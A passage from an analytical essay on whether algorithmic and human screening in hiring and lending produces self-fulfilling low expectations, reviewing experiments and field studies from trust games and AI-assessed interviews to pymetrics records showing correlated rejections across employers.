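A low score might also change people's behaviour after a screener has accepted them. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, studied this with a game in which an investor can keep 10 units of money or hand them to a borrower. If the investor hands them over, the experimenters triple them to 30. The borrower then decides how much to pay back and faces no penalty for paying nothing.

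Bauer and Gill recruited the 566 borrowers online and first had them answer a questionnaire. A machine-learning model used some of the answers to predict whether each person would repay more than 10 units, which would leave the investor better off. The model was real, but its predictions were correct only 63% of the time on test data. Before learning their own prediction, borrowers said how much they would repay if it was favourable and how much if it was unfavourable. Because each borrower made both decisions, any difference between the two amounts cannot come from the model correctly identifying less generous people.

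Some borrowers learned that the investor had seen the prediction before deciding, while others learned that the investor had not. A baseline group played without any prediction. Everyone guessed how much the investor expected to get back.

| Prediction | Average repayment | Repayment that borrowers thought the investor expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.15 | 12.56 |
| Favourable, investor saw it | 13.45 | 13.76 |
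| Favourable, investor did not see it | 13.22 | 13.96 |
| Unfavourable, investor saw it | 9.13 | 5.79 |
| Unfavourable, investor did not see it | 10.45 | 9.14 |

Repayments moved towards the prediction in every case. Bauer and Gill propose two explanations. One is anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever figure or label one is given and adjust too little. A borrower who hears that she is unlikely to repay much takes that as her starting point for what is normal. This can happen even if nobody else knows the prediction, and it fits the fall from 12.15 to 10.45.

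The other explanation is that an unfavourable prediction can serve as an excuse for returning less. If the investor saw it and lent the money anyway, the borrower can tell herself that he never expected much back. Psychologists call this moral wiggle room, and it fits the further fall from 10.45 to 9.13. A favourable prediction offers no such excuse, and whether the investor had seen it made no significant difference.

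The borrowers' guesses about what the investor expected support this account. Once Bauer and Gill controlled for these guesses, the prediction itself had almost no effect on repayment. However, borrowers guessed after deciding what to repay, so some may have given a lower guess to justify their decision.

Two more groups of borrowers were told that the prediction came from human experts, though it came from a rule that imitated the judgments of behavioural researchers. When the investor had invested despite an unfavourable prediction, repayments moved towards the prediction only if borrowers were told it came from an algorithm. Bauer and Gill suspect that borrowers expect other people to distrust algorithms. If so, an investor would show particular faith in a borrower by overruling an expert but not by overruling an algorithm.

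This effect does not require a lower return to investing. A unit that the borrower keeps is worth one unit to her whatever the prediction, so her financial incentives never change. The effect could therefore appear in markets with only one equilibrium, where Coate and Loury's trap is impossible. However, it concerns how people behave after they are accepted, not whether they become qualified beforehand, so it supports conditions 3 and 4 only loosely.

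The most worrying implication of Bauer and Gill's experiment is for condition 5. They used a survey question about returning favours to classify borrowers as generous or selfish, and found that the predictions mainly affected people for whom they were wrong. Generous borrowers repaid 13.73 units on average without a prediction and 9.49 after an unfavourable one that the investor had seen. Selfish borrowers repaid 9.41 without a prediction and 12.46 after a favourable one. The model's dividing line was 10, so in both cases the average repayment ended up on the side that had been wrongly predicted. A lender reviewing its records would count many of these mistakes as correct predictions. The trial hires in Northtown could mislead employers in the same way if the people hired knew that the program had rated them poorly.

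It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. Investors in a pilot study went against an unfavourable prediction only 15.4% of the time, so most people with a low score would never get the chance to behave as badly as predicted. Real borrowers also damage their credit records if they fail to repay, which gives them a strong reason to ignore what the lender seems to expect. Asking people for two decisions side by side may encourage them to give two different answers, although Bauer and Gill cite research that supports the method.

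### Guessing what an AI assessor wants

The borrowers knew their possible scores, but job applicants often have to guess what a program selects for. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants on what people do when they know only that an AI or a human will assess them. Participants consistently described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them.

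In one study, participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI. In another study, some people were told that an AI would assess them first and a human would make the final decision. Their results fell between those of people who expected only an AI and those of people who expected only a human.

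The reason seems to be a common assumption that AI values analysis more than feeling. Goergen and colleagues tested this by trying to change the assumption. The effect disappeared when they asked people to think of reasons their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. When they asked for reasons an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotion and intuition, people presented themselves as slightly less analytical than they did to a human.

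This is good evidence for the first half of condition 3, that people act on what they believe about the standard. Nobody had told the participants that the AI preferred analytical people. The nineteen-year-old's friends could plausibly influence her in the same way with their stories about the program.

The effect also appeared when people had something to gain, though it was small. One study asked 1,789 people to rank eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, and the ranking helped decide who could join a paid research pool. Adding up the ranks of the four analytical qualities gives a score from 10 (most analytical) to 26 (least analytical). The median score was 16 for people who expected an algorithm and 18 for those who expected a person. On the freelancing site Upwork, applicants for an event-planning job rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 for an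 AI and 4.02 for a human, but Goergen and colleagues could not guarantee that assignment was random.

Small shifts can still change who gets a job. In one study, 27% of participants would have qualified only with an AI assessor if an employer had wanted people who rated themselves above 6 out of 7. That probably overstates the difference, since people's answers vary from day to day and some participants would have qualified only with a human assessor.

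The second half of condition 3 requires a change in real qualifications, but participants here changed only how they described themselves. In response to an exploratory question, the closest measure of investment, they said they would put less effort into a task if an AI was assessing them. This would matter a great deal if it held for real training, but so far it is only a stated intention about an unspecified task.

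The assumption matters for shared screening because it concerns AI in general, so employers might buy unrelated programs from competing suppliers and still get the same reaction from applicants. But a reaction that everyone shares does not separate one group from another. In a representative US sample, the effect was stronger among younger people, while knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it made no clear difference. One group in particular would be discouraged only if its members believed that AI is harder on them than on others, as the nineteen-year-old's friends do.

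### Stakes, time and announced rules

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. Those in the game with green and purple workers earned $24.46 on average, and training normally cost them $2. The online borrowers earned $3.26 for about ten minutes. The bookkeeping course, by contrast, costs $2,000 and takes up most evenings for a year. Larger stakes could make the trap stronger, because the Melbourne students, who trained more than was profitable, might not do so at that price. They could also make it weaker, because someone about to spend $2,000 has good reason to find out whether her friends are right about the program.

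The experiment also ran on a much shorter time scale than a real labor market. The green and purple workers made 40 or 50 decisions within an hour and could correct a mistake in the next round, whereas people usually choose an education only once or twice and wait years for the results. The workers stayed the same throughout, so firms' beliefs about purple workers were about the same people whose behavior they had already seen. In a real market, new applicants arrive each year and face a standard based on earlier applicants' records. Beliefs might change faster with this turnover, because newcomers have not yet been discouraged by their own experience, or more slowly, because few of them know that anything has changed.

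The researchers also told participants most of what they needed to know. Green and purple workers knew the payoffs, could follow hiring rates on screen, and knew when firms were subsidised. Outside the laboratory, an employer can change its software without applicants noticing. If a program became lenient towards the nineteen-year-old's neighbourhood but her friends kept repeating the old stories, nobody would have a new reason to train. The supplier would then see no improvement and might go back to the strict standard. An experiment in which participants are told the rules can't show how often this would happen.

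The effect of sharing data is also largely untested. In the game with green and purple workers, all firms saw the same averages, which is a form of shared data, but there were no sessions in which each firm saw only its own past workers. Such sessions would be easy to add and would show whether a common record makes low expectations harder to change. Hiding what rejected workers had done would bring the firms' position even closer to that of a real screener.

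## Field studies of how people respond to those who judge them

In field studies, people have wages, exam grades and loans at stake, but researchers rarely observe the screener's belief, the standard and people's response together. People also respond in different ways. Suppose the nineteen-year-old thinks the hiring program is strict towards her neighbourhood. She might skip the bookkeeping course, get a chatbot to fill her application with bookkeeping terms, or stop applying to the eight firms that use the program. Each could leave her without an office job. But Coate and Loury's model requires the share of qualified people in her neighbourhood to fall, and only skipping the course has that effect. The other two responses change what the screener sees but not her skills.

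### Expecting discrimination at work

In England, pupils who expected discrimination did better at school, although the basic model predicts that people who expect a strict standard will often invest less. Dickerson, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipated labour market discrimination and educational achievement*, used a survey that asked 3,483 pupils from ethnic minorities, aged about 14 or 15, whether they expected to face discrimination at work. About 16% said yes, with rates of 11% among Indian pupils and 29% among Black Caribbean pupils.

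A year later, the pupils sat GCSEs, the national exams at the end of compulsory schooling. Those who expected discrimination scored about a quarter of a grade higher in English, maths and science than pupils of the same ethnic background in the same region who did not expect it. They were also about 8 percentage points more likely to get at least five good grades including English and maths, and more likely to do homework every weekday evening.

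One explanation is that employers can easily see exam grades, whereas Coate and Loury's model applies to qualities that are hard to observe, such as good working habits. The economists Kevin Lang and Michael Manove argue that if employers find it harder to judge minority applicants directly, they rely more on certificates, which gives those applicants more reason to earn them. Suppose a certificate turned every qualified person's unclear result in the running example into a pass. Investing would be worth 100 even under the strict standard, so everyone would invest and the low-investment equilibrium would disappear. This works only if the screener recognizes the certificate.

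The English result is an association, and pupils who expect discrimination may also be more ambitious or better informed. Dickerson and colleagues controlled for family background, attitudes, indicators of ability and discrimination by teachers. They calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter much more than these factors to explain the result. Still, GCSEs are free and every pupil has to take some, so the extra effort may not carry over to a course that costs $2,000. An earlier study by Fernández-Reino used the same survey and found that, among pupils with similar grades, those who expected discrimination were as likely as others to continue to academic courses.

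Expected discrimination may also affect what people study. In *Anticipated Discrimination and Major Choice*, Lepage, Li and Zafar (2025) combined student records from a large university in the American Midwest with a survey. Women were less likely than men to study science, engineering, business or economics, and they expected more discrimination in those fields than in others. These expectations helped explain women's choices of courses and majors, but not men's.

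The women who entered those fields were more able on average, and they earned higher grades for a given level of ability. An employer in one of these fields would therefore see few female applicants, but strong ones. That should raise its opinion of women who apply, even if discouragement has reduced the number of women with the relevant degree. For a belief about applicants to be self-fulfilling, the group's applicants would have to be less qualified instead.

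Batistich, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Discrimination and Optimal Mismatch in College Major Selection*, found strong evidence that statistical discrimination influences Black students' choice of major too. In their model, it can push Black students towards harder or easier majors than similar white students choose, depending on how much employers discriminate. Neither study of majors changed employers' beliefs, so both are weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

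### Easier admission and effort at school

Changes in admission rules provide a closer test, because researchers can see how hard pupils work before they apply. Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024), in *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, studied a US Supreme Court ruling that brought back racial preferences in college admissions in three states. In Texas, the gaps between racial groups in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed. The policy had most increased the return to studying for minority pupils in the top half of the test-score distribution, and they improved most.

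Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022, *Affirmative action and human capital investment*) ran a randomized experiment in which they paid students according to their rank in a maths exam and tracked their practice on a maths website. Giving disadvantaged students an advantage in the ranking made most of them study more and score higher. The most able of them scored lower, perhaps because they could now earn a good payment with less work. On average, both study and scores rose.

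The main evidence in the other direction comes from Chile. A government programme, PACE, guaranteed a place at a selective college to pupils from disadvantaged schools who finished in the top 15% of their year. *Beliefs and the Incentive Effects of Preferential College Admissions* (Tincani, Kosse and Miglino, 2026) followed 9,006 pupils in 128 schools, half of which joined the programme by lottery. The guarantee raised enrolment at selective colleges by 3 percentage points, to about a third above the rate in the other schools. Five years after school, the share who had stayed enrolled or graduated was 1.5 percentage points higher.

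However, pupils' effort and achievement in their last years at school fell by 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The fall affected pupils at all levels, including many who had little chance of finishing in the top 15%. Tincani and colleagues found no sign that schools had changed their teaching or that pupils had changed their minds about how much a degree would earn them.

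Effort fell most among pupils who believed they were well above the top-15% line and so thought they could relax. Many pupils overestimated both their ability and their rank in the class. Pupils also saw little connection between working hard at school and doing well in college, and overestimated their chances of staying enrolled. The basic model might have predicted more effort, because the return to investing is low when the standard is far out of reach and can rise when it comes closer. These pupils' test scores two years before the end of school were 1.4 standard deviations below those of typical college entrants.

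Condition 3, that people perceive the standard and respond to it, must therefore also require that they have an accurate view of where they stand. Tincani and colleagues used their data to estimate how pupils would behave if they held different beliefs. If all pupils had judged their prospects correctly, both with and without the programme, the guarantee would have slightly increased effort. But correcting all the mistaken beliefs of only the PACE pupils would have reduced their effort further, because they had also been too optimistic about getting into college by the regular route and staying there. Telling them only that work at school helps students stay in college would have limited the fall in effort without reducing enrolment.

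These results complicate the remedy for Southtown, in which employers announce a more lenient standard and wait for people to train. If people there overestimated their chances as the Chilean pupils did, some might train less. A supplier that saw the share of qualified applicants fall might then conclude that the strict standard was right. The comparison is imperfect because only 15% of a class can finish in the top 15%, while employers in the running example can hire everyone who meets the standard.

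Carlana, Miglino and Tincani (2024), in *How Far Can Inclusion Go*, found that PACE improved later employment outcomes for the average pupil it targeted, especially for women, so a fall in effort doesn't mean that the pupils were worse off.

### Cashiers and biased managers

A low opinion can also affect people who already have the job. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers in 34 French grocery stores. The cashiers had six-month contracts and no say over their shifts, which a computer assigned to match expected demand. Each cashier therefore worked with different managers on different days, nearly at random.

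The managers took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words on a screen. Managers counted as more biased if they sorted faster when North African names shared a side of the screen with words for bad employees than when French names did. Glover and colleagues then compared how the work of minority and majority cashiers changed when a manager was one standard deviation more biased.

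| | Average for all cashiers | Change for minority cashiers, relative to majority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of shifts | 1.0 percentage point more |
| Time at work, compared with schedule | 0.1 minutes less | 3.3 minutes less |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 fewer |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | 1.2 seconds more |

The changes in speed are small, but the increase in absence is large, and a cashier could lose the job after three absences. Glover and colleagues estimate that minority cashiers would have earned 2.5% more without the bias, since the stores paid by the hour. The true effects may be larger, because a person's score on this test varies considerably between attempts.

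Glover and colleagues later surveyed former cashiers by phone, and about half responded. Minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them, and those managers gave them less cleaning to do. But minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers in general had worked better under managers they remembered. The most likely explanation is that biased managers spent less time talking to minority cashiers and supervising them, so the cashiers made less effort. These managers may also have asked minority cashiers to stay late less often, which would reduce the cashiers' hours without their choosing it.

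This differs from Coate and Loury's model, in which workers invest in skills before they are hired. The study compares the same cashier on different days, and she would keep any skill she had learned when a biased manager was on duty. Her work could also recover by the next shift, while someone who skipped a year of training would need a year to catch up. A more lenient hiring standard would bring more minority cashiers into the stores but would not change how managers treated them.

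The stores' hiring could still make the problem hard to see. Minority and majority cashiers performed about equally on average. But with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more customers than majority cashiers, and the average minority cashier rose from the 53rd to the 79th percentile of performance. Glover and colleagues suggest that the chain may have set a higher hiring standard for minority applicants to make up for minority cashiers' weaker performance under biased managers.

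An audit comparing average performance would show the two groups to be equal, and auditors might conclude that hiring was fair. A program trained on the same records might detect that minority applicants with stronger applications did no better at work than majority applicants with weaker ones. It could then keep the higher standard for minority applicants, although the managers had caused part of the difference. Its hiring decisions would preserve the effects of the managers' bias, even though the program would not discourage anyone from training in this case.

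### Loan terms and repayment

Lenders can influence how borrowers behave through the terms they offer. A borrower with a low score may have to pay a higher interest rate, which makes repayment harder and gives her less to gain from it. If she then defaults, the low score will look more accurate than it was.

It is hard to tell from ordinary loan records whether high interest rates cause defaults, because people who accept expensive loans may already be more likely to default. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated the two effects in an experiment with a South African lender, which mailed offers with random interest rates to about 58,000 former clients. The lender approved 4,348 of the 5,028 who applied. It then surprised some borrowers with a lower rate than they had accepted. It also promised some of them the same low rate on future loans for a year if they stayed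 in good standing.

Borrowers who had accepted the same offer therefore got different terms by chance. Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence that the terms affected repayment, and weaker evidence that higher offers had attracted riskier borrowers. They roughly estimate that 13% to 21% of default came from borrowers' response to their incentives. Repeat borrowers at this lender usually defaulted about 15% of the time, so this would amount to two or three defaults per 100 loans.

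The extra defaults caused by a higher interest rate may not be enough to justify it. The surprise discounts averaged 3.5 percentage points a month, and most loans lasted four months. Suppose that charging the full rate caused three extra defaults per 100 loans, and that the lender lost the whole loan each time. The lender would lose 3% of the money lent, but it would earn almost 9% in extra interest, even if borrowers repaid a quarter of the loan each month. On these assumptions, the higher rate makes the borrowers look worse, but the extra defaults account for only about a third of the extra interest. The lender would need other reasons to charge so much, such as a real difference in risk or a lack of competition.

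The effect could be more damaging if it spread to other lenders. This lender reported defaults to credit bureaus, so if it misjudged a borrower and its high rate helped cause her to default, the default could lower the credit score that other lenders saw.

The promise of cheaper future loans comes closest to the basic model, because a borrower who repays on time is investing in a better record. A lender that expected little of a group and didn't offer its members this reward would give them less reason to build a good record. But everyone in the experiment had borrowed before and repaid well, and the lender typically charged about 200% annual interest. Borrowers with cheaper loans or no credit history might respond differently.

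### Applicants who stay away from recorded interviews

Experiments with AI screening have mostly measured whether people apply and how they present themselves. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned most applicants to a recorded interview, in which applicants answered questions online without an interviewer. These interviews used either video or only audio, and either AI or human recruiters were to assess them. Another 94 applicants got a live online interview, and a control group had no interview.

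Requiring a recorded interview reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, while requiring a live one reduced it by 17. These figures imply that about 85% continued with no interview, 68% with a live one and 40% with a recorded one. The live-interview estimate is uncertain by roughly ten points either way because that group was small. Recorded interviews deterred even the most qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete them.

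To find out why, Avery and colleagues described the two kinds of interview to more than 600 other people interested in the jobs. Participants expected more competition in recorded interviews because they thought employers would invite more candidates to them. They also considered recorded interviews less fair. The 45-point fall covers recorded interviews for both human and AI assessment, so it measures people's reaction to the recorded format and not to AI alone.

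Some of the applicants who dropped out may have been avoiding a screener that would have scored them favorably. Avery and colleagues had both professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool assess the completed interviews. The AI scored women and underrepresented racial minorities higher than the recruiters did. On a shortlist based on its scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher and the share of minority candidates over 7 points higher. Its scores were also at least twice as good at predicting who would be doing well in the job market a year later.

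Employers' low belief about applicants can come true without anyone losing skills, but only if qualified people stop applying at a higher rate than unqualified people. In Northtown, 60% of the group is qualified, but employers believe only 40% is. Suppose half of the qualified people stop applying and all of the unqualified people continue. Then 30 of every 70 applicants are qualified. That is 43%, just below the employers' break-even point of 45%, so the employers would be right to stay strict with the people who apply.

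If applying were burdensome, the running example would predict the reverse. Under the strict standard, a qualified person has a 40% chance of success and an unqualified person has none, so unqualified people have more reason not to apply. The remaining applicants would be better than employers expected, which should make employers more lenient. But qualified people may also have better alternatives and less patience with an unpleasant process. Avery and colleagues found that recorded interviews put off the most qualified applicants, so it is risky to assume that a burdensome process would mainly deter unqualified people.

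The experiment doesn't show whether anyone gave up on training. Avery and colleagues tracked applicants' careers on LinkedIn for a year, so a similar study could also record whether they took courses or learned new skills. That would help distinguish applicants who dislike recorded interviews and apply elsewhere from those who decide learning more skills is pointless.

### Choosing a human or an AI interviewer

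Employers could let applicants avoid a screener they distrust, but the choice itself may hurt the applicants' chances. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi studied this by randomly assigning 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

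Applicants tend to choose the interviewer with whom they expect to look stronger, so their choice contains information about them. Jabarian and Reshidi used the experiment's data to model what happens when employers ignore or use this information. If employers ignore the choice, they hire more people, including more unsuitable ones, so applicants gain and employers lose. If employers use the choice without applicants knowing, they hire more accurately, and strong applicants gain while weak ones lose. When applicants know that the choice matters, employers and strong applicants still gain slightly, and weak applicants remain worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

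Choosing an interviewer polishes the signal because it affects how an applicant comes across without changing what she can do. The choice could still hurt applicants who avoid AI for reasons unrelated to their ability. Suppose employers had learned that applicants who choose a human are weaker on average. If the nineteen-year-old chose a human because of her friends' stories about the program, the employer would lower its estimate of her, even if she had taken the course. The experiment has not tested this, and the gains and losses for employers who take the choice into account come from the model.

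Judging by the same model, employers and applicants together would do best if employers combined human and AI interviews. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue for combining several judgments of each applicant. Using both kinds of interview would also spare applicants from guessing which interviewer would favour them.

### When AI writes the cover letter

Polishing a signal can also make it less useful for everyone. In April 2023, the online job platform Freelancer.com gave some members a tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) analysed 5.8 million applications from the months before and after in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. Employers could not see who had access to the tool or who had used it. About 65% of members with access tried it at least once, and it wrote 17% of all cover letters.

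Access to the tool made cover letters match job descriptions more closely, by 0.16 standard deviations on average. Applicants who used it improved by an estimated 1.31 standard deviations, and those who had written less tailored letters before gained most. Access may also have raised the chance that an employer would contact the applicant by about 5%, but that estimate is fragile. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool arrived, so Cui and colleagues had to assume that GPT-4's effects had levelled off by then.

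Employers came to rely less on the letters. The correlation between a tailored letter and an employer's reply fell by 52%, starting in the first month. The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work, perhaps because they noticed sooner that the letters had changed. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who still wrote careful letters themselves benefited less from the effort.

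In the running example, suppose unqualified people use AI to turn half of their fails into unclear results, and employers have no other evidence. Unqualified people would then get unclear results 60% of the time, as qualified people do. Under the lenient standard, they would have a 60% chance of the job, so investing would be worth only 40, the same as under the strict standard. Accepting unclear results would be worthwhile for employers only if at least 71% of the group were qualified, so employers would become strict and 40% of the group would invest.

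The high-investment equilibrium would therefore disappear for every group that used AI in this way, even if employers had initially thought highly of the group. The low share of qualified people would not be self-fulfilling, because a more optimistic belief would no longer come true. To restore the high-investment equilibrium, employers would need evidence that is harder to polish.

On Freelancer.com, employers turned to applicants' work histories. The correlation between getting a reply and an applicant's reputation score, which summarizes past work and reviews on the platform, rose by 22%. Earning a good reputation takes work, so relying on it may encourage people to do that work well. But newcomers can't earn one until somebody hires them, and Cui and colleagues warn that the change may favour established workers. A group that employers had rarely hired would have fewer members with a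 strong record, however skilled they were.

Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or the share of jobs that workers completed. They consider this preliminary because their data end five months after the launch. Five months is long enough for employers to change how they read applications, but probably too short to show whether newcomers who struggled to get a first job stopped learning the skills it required.

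## Records of deployed systems: how much is shared and how often verdicts agree

Researchers usually see one employer's files, which don't show how its applicants fared elsewhere. A vendor that screens for many employers can track the same person across them. Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics records that link applications across employers for 3.4 million people, who submitted 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion.

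Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. A model then turned the results into a score for the position. On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants. Bommasani and colleagues could not see what the employers did with the recommendations, but they treat the other 42% as rejections because each position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read.

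### Race, one position at a time

US regulators compare each group's pass rate at a screening step with the highest group's pass rate. If the ratio is below four fifths and the gap is too large to be chance, they call it adverse impact, which can lead to an investigation.

Across all positions together, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.90, so nothing looks wrong. But the rule is meant for one job at a time, and gaps in different jobs can cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still recommend equal shares of each overall. Taking each position separately, they found the following:

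| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Group members who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Recommendations the group missed there, compared with the most successful group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

For Hispanic and white applicants, fewer than 1% of positions showed adverse impact. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the analysis leaves out positions where fewer than 30 did, so the true numbers are probably higher.

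These gaps matter for discrimination law, but they don't look like the result of one low expectation applied across a whole market. The vendor's data showed adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent made-up applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The two measures differ, but the vendor's rate is not far from the rate among these separate employers.

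The pymetrics models also differed from Coate and Loury's employers, who see an applicant's group and set a standard for it. The models used game results, which don't include race, and pymetrics tried to remove racial gaps from each model. A group can do worse under such a model even if it contains nothing like a belief about the group.

### Ten applications, ten rejections

Most people in the records (84%) applied only once. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, 4% got none, which is about 21 people. To judge whether this is more than chance, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often it would happen if the verdicts were independent:

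baseline = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Here k is the number of positions and s₁ to sₖ are the shares of applicants that each position's model recommends. They calculated the baseline for each applicant's own list of positions and averaged the results. It shows how often every application would fail if a different person applied to each position. If every position recommended 58% of applicants, the baseline would be about 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten, so we would expect none of the 522 to fail everywhere. The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications, by far more than luck could explain.

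Different employers' use of the same model explains little of this. Employers shared 42 of the 555 models, which linked 142 pairs of employers, but very few people applied to both employers in a pair. The reuse of stored game results for 330 days probably matters more. Repeated use of a model within one company may also matter, because the analysis counts positions, not employers, and there were about three positions per model. Someone who applied for several jobs at one company may therefore have been screened by the same model more than once.

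These people might have done better by applying elsewhere. When Bommasani and colleagues simulated the verdicts of 495 models on 939 randomly chosen applicants, as described earlier, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models, or 11%. That applicant would still have about a one-in-three chance of being rejected by all ten of ten randomly picked models, and would need 27 applications for a 95% chance of at least one recommendation.

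People don't pick jobs at random, so the researchers also limited each applicant to models that had screened some of the same people as the models the applicant had actually faced. This left each applicant with 145 models on average. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the verdicts had been independent.

### Would separate screeners have agreed less?

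Bommasani and colleagues suggest that this excess may be distinctive to centralized algorithmic screening, because it doesn't appear in the data from Kline, Rose and Walters, where many separate employers made the decisions. Of the made-up applicants in that data who applied to two positions, 58.2% got no callback, compared with the 57.7% expected if the decisions were independent. Of those who applied to ten, 3.2% got no callback, compared with an expected 6.4%, but there were only 124 of these applicants. Overall, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

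This comparison is weak because the design of the résumés would lead us to expect independent decisions. Kline and his co-authors made the résumés equally appealing so that any difference in callbacks would reveal discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues then treated résumés as coming from the same person if they matched on name and a few traits such as sex, age group and club memberships. Such a "person" has no lasting strengths or weaknesses for employers to agree about. Even if all 108 companies had used the same program, their decisions might have looked independent, because the program would have read a somewhat different résumé each time.

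Discrimination could have produced some agreement, but the racial gap in callbacks was only about two percentage points. If half of the applicants had a 26% chance of a callback and half had a 24% chance, 5.7% would fail ten times in a row, compared with 5.6% if everyone had a 25% chance.

Some applicants are consistently more likely to fail screening than others, even when the methods are unrelated. Suppose ten employers each use a different, unrelated method, and 12% of applicants pass any one method 10% of the time, while everyone else passes 65% of the time. The average pass rate is then 58%, as at pymetrics. About 9% of applicants would fail four screenings out of four, and about 4% would fail ten out of ten, close to the pymetrics figures of 10% and 4%. The employers in this example share no screening method, so an excess over the independence baseline cannot show that sharing caused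 it. The 12% could be worse at the job, or separate employers could hold the same prejudice against them.

The people who applied ten times are also unusual. People normally stop applying once they get a job, so those still looking after nine attempts probably include many whom any screener would tend to reject. The simulation avoids this problem by drawing applicants at random, and its verdicts still agree more often than they would if they were independent. But it can't remove the lasting differences between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside measure of applicants' quality, so they can't say whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

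A better test would have one vendor and several unrelated ones judge the same real applicants. The pymetrics records might also help, because people who reapplied after 330 days could play the games again. If two verdicts on a person agreed much more often when they were based on the same session than on different sessions, reusing the data would be a likely cause. Researchers would need new permission to check this, since Bommasani and colleagues' access to the data ended in December 2025.

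For now, the study is good evidence that one vendor's verdicts tend to agree. I would not treat it as evidence of how much more they agree than separate employers' verdicts do, which is what condition 2 requires.

### Games and bookkeeping

The records contain no information about training, and game results may reveal little about its effects. A year of bookkeeping classes probably does little to change a person's processing speed or willingness to take risks. If it changes neither, trained and untrained people pass the games equally often, and training brings no reward at this stage, whatever the passing standard. It can then help only those who reach the interview.

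That still affects the decision to train. Suppose each person makes one application, and interviewers use the test from the running example. If 58.3% of a group gets through the games, training is worth 58.3% of 80, or about 47, when interviewers are lenient. That is just enough to keep them lenient, because they need about 45% to be qualified. If 52.5% gets through, training is worth only 42, so interviewers become strict and the value of training falls to 21.

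These are the overall pass rates of white and Black applicants at pymetrics. The difference in training is so large only because the break-even point lies between 42 and 47, and the difference would be smaller if people could apply several times. In this example, training less would not make the second group do worse in the games. The interviewers would see fewer qualified people, but the program would have no new reason to reject anyone, so this process differs from one in which a program's low estimate comes true.

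### How much hiring software is shared

Jobscan's *Applicant Tracking System (ATS) Usage Report* (2026) is the most recent count of hiring software. Jobscan, which sells tools for improving résumés, checked the careers pages of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. It found applicant tracking systems, which receive, store and sort applications, at 487 of them. Over 40% of the 500 used Workday and 12% used SuccessFactors. Two of these companies picked at random would both use Workday about one time in six.

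Smaller employers use a wider mix of vendors. Among 13,130 companies that Jobscan's users had looked at since 2016, 19.0% used Greenhouse, 17.5% Workday, 15.6% Lever and 14.4% iCIMS. Two companies picked at random would both use the same one of these four about one time in nine. Some of these data are old, and the companies are not a representative sample.

Two employers with the same tracking system don't necessarily share a verdict, because the system may only store applications for people to read. A vendor's customer total is even less informative. Workday (2026) counts more than 11,500 organizations and over 65% of the Fortune 500 as customers, but those figures cover all its products, including accounting. Its AI scoring runs only for customers that switch it on. HR Dive reports that the judge in a lawsuit against Workday ordered the company to list the customers that had enabled its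 HiredScore features.

Workday also told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). That figure indicates the scale but doesn't separate people's decisions from the software's. Workday also argued that a tool's effects could vary between employers because it might train itself on each one's workforce. If so, Workday's customers, like most of pymetrics's, share a vendor but not a model.

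HireVue, which sells video interviews and other assessments, is closer to a screener in the sense used here. According to May 2023 figures that Bommasani and colleagues cite, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies and eight of the ten biggest federal agencies used its algorithms. These figures again count customers, and a customer may use a product for a few jobs or for all of them.

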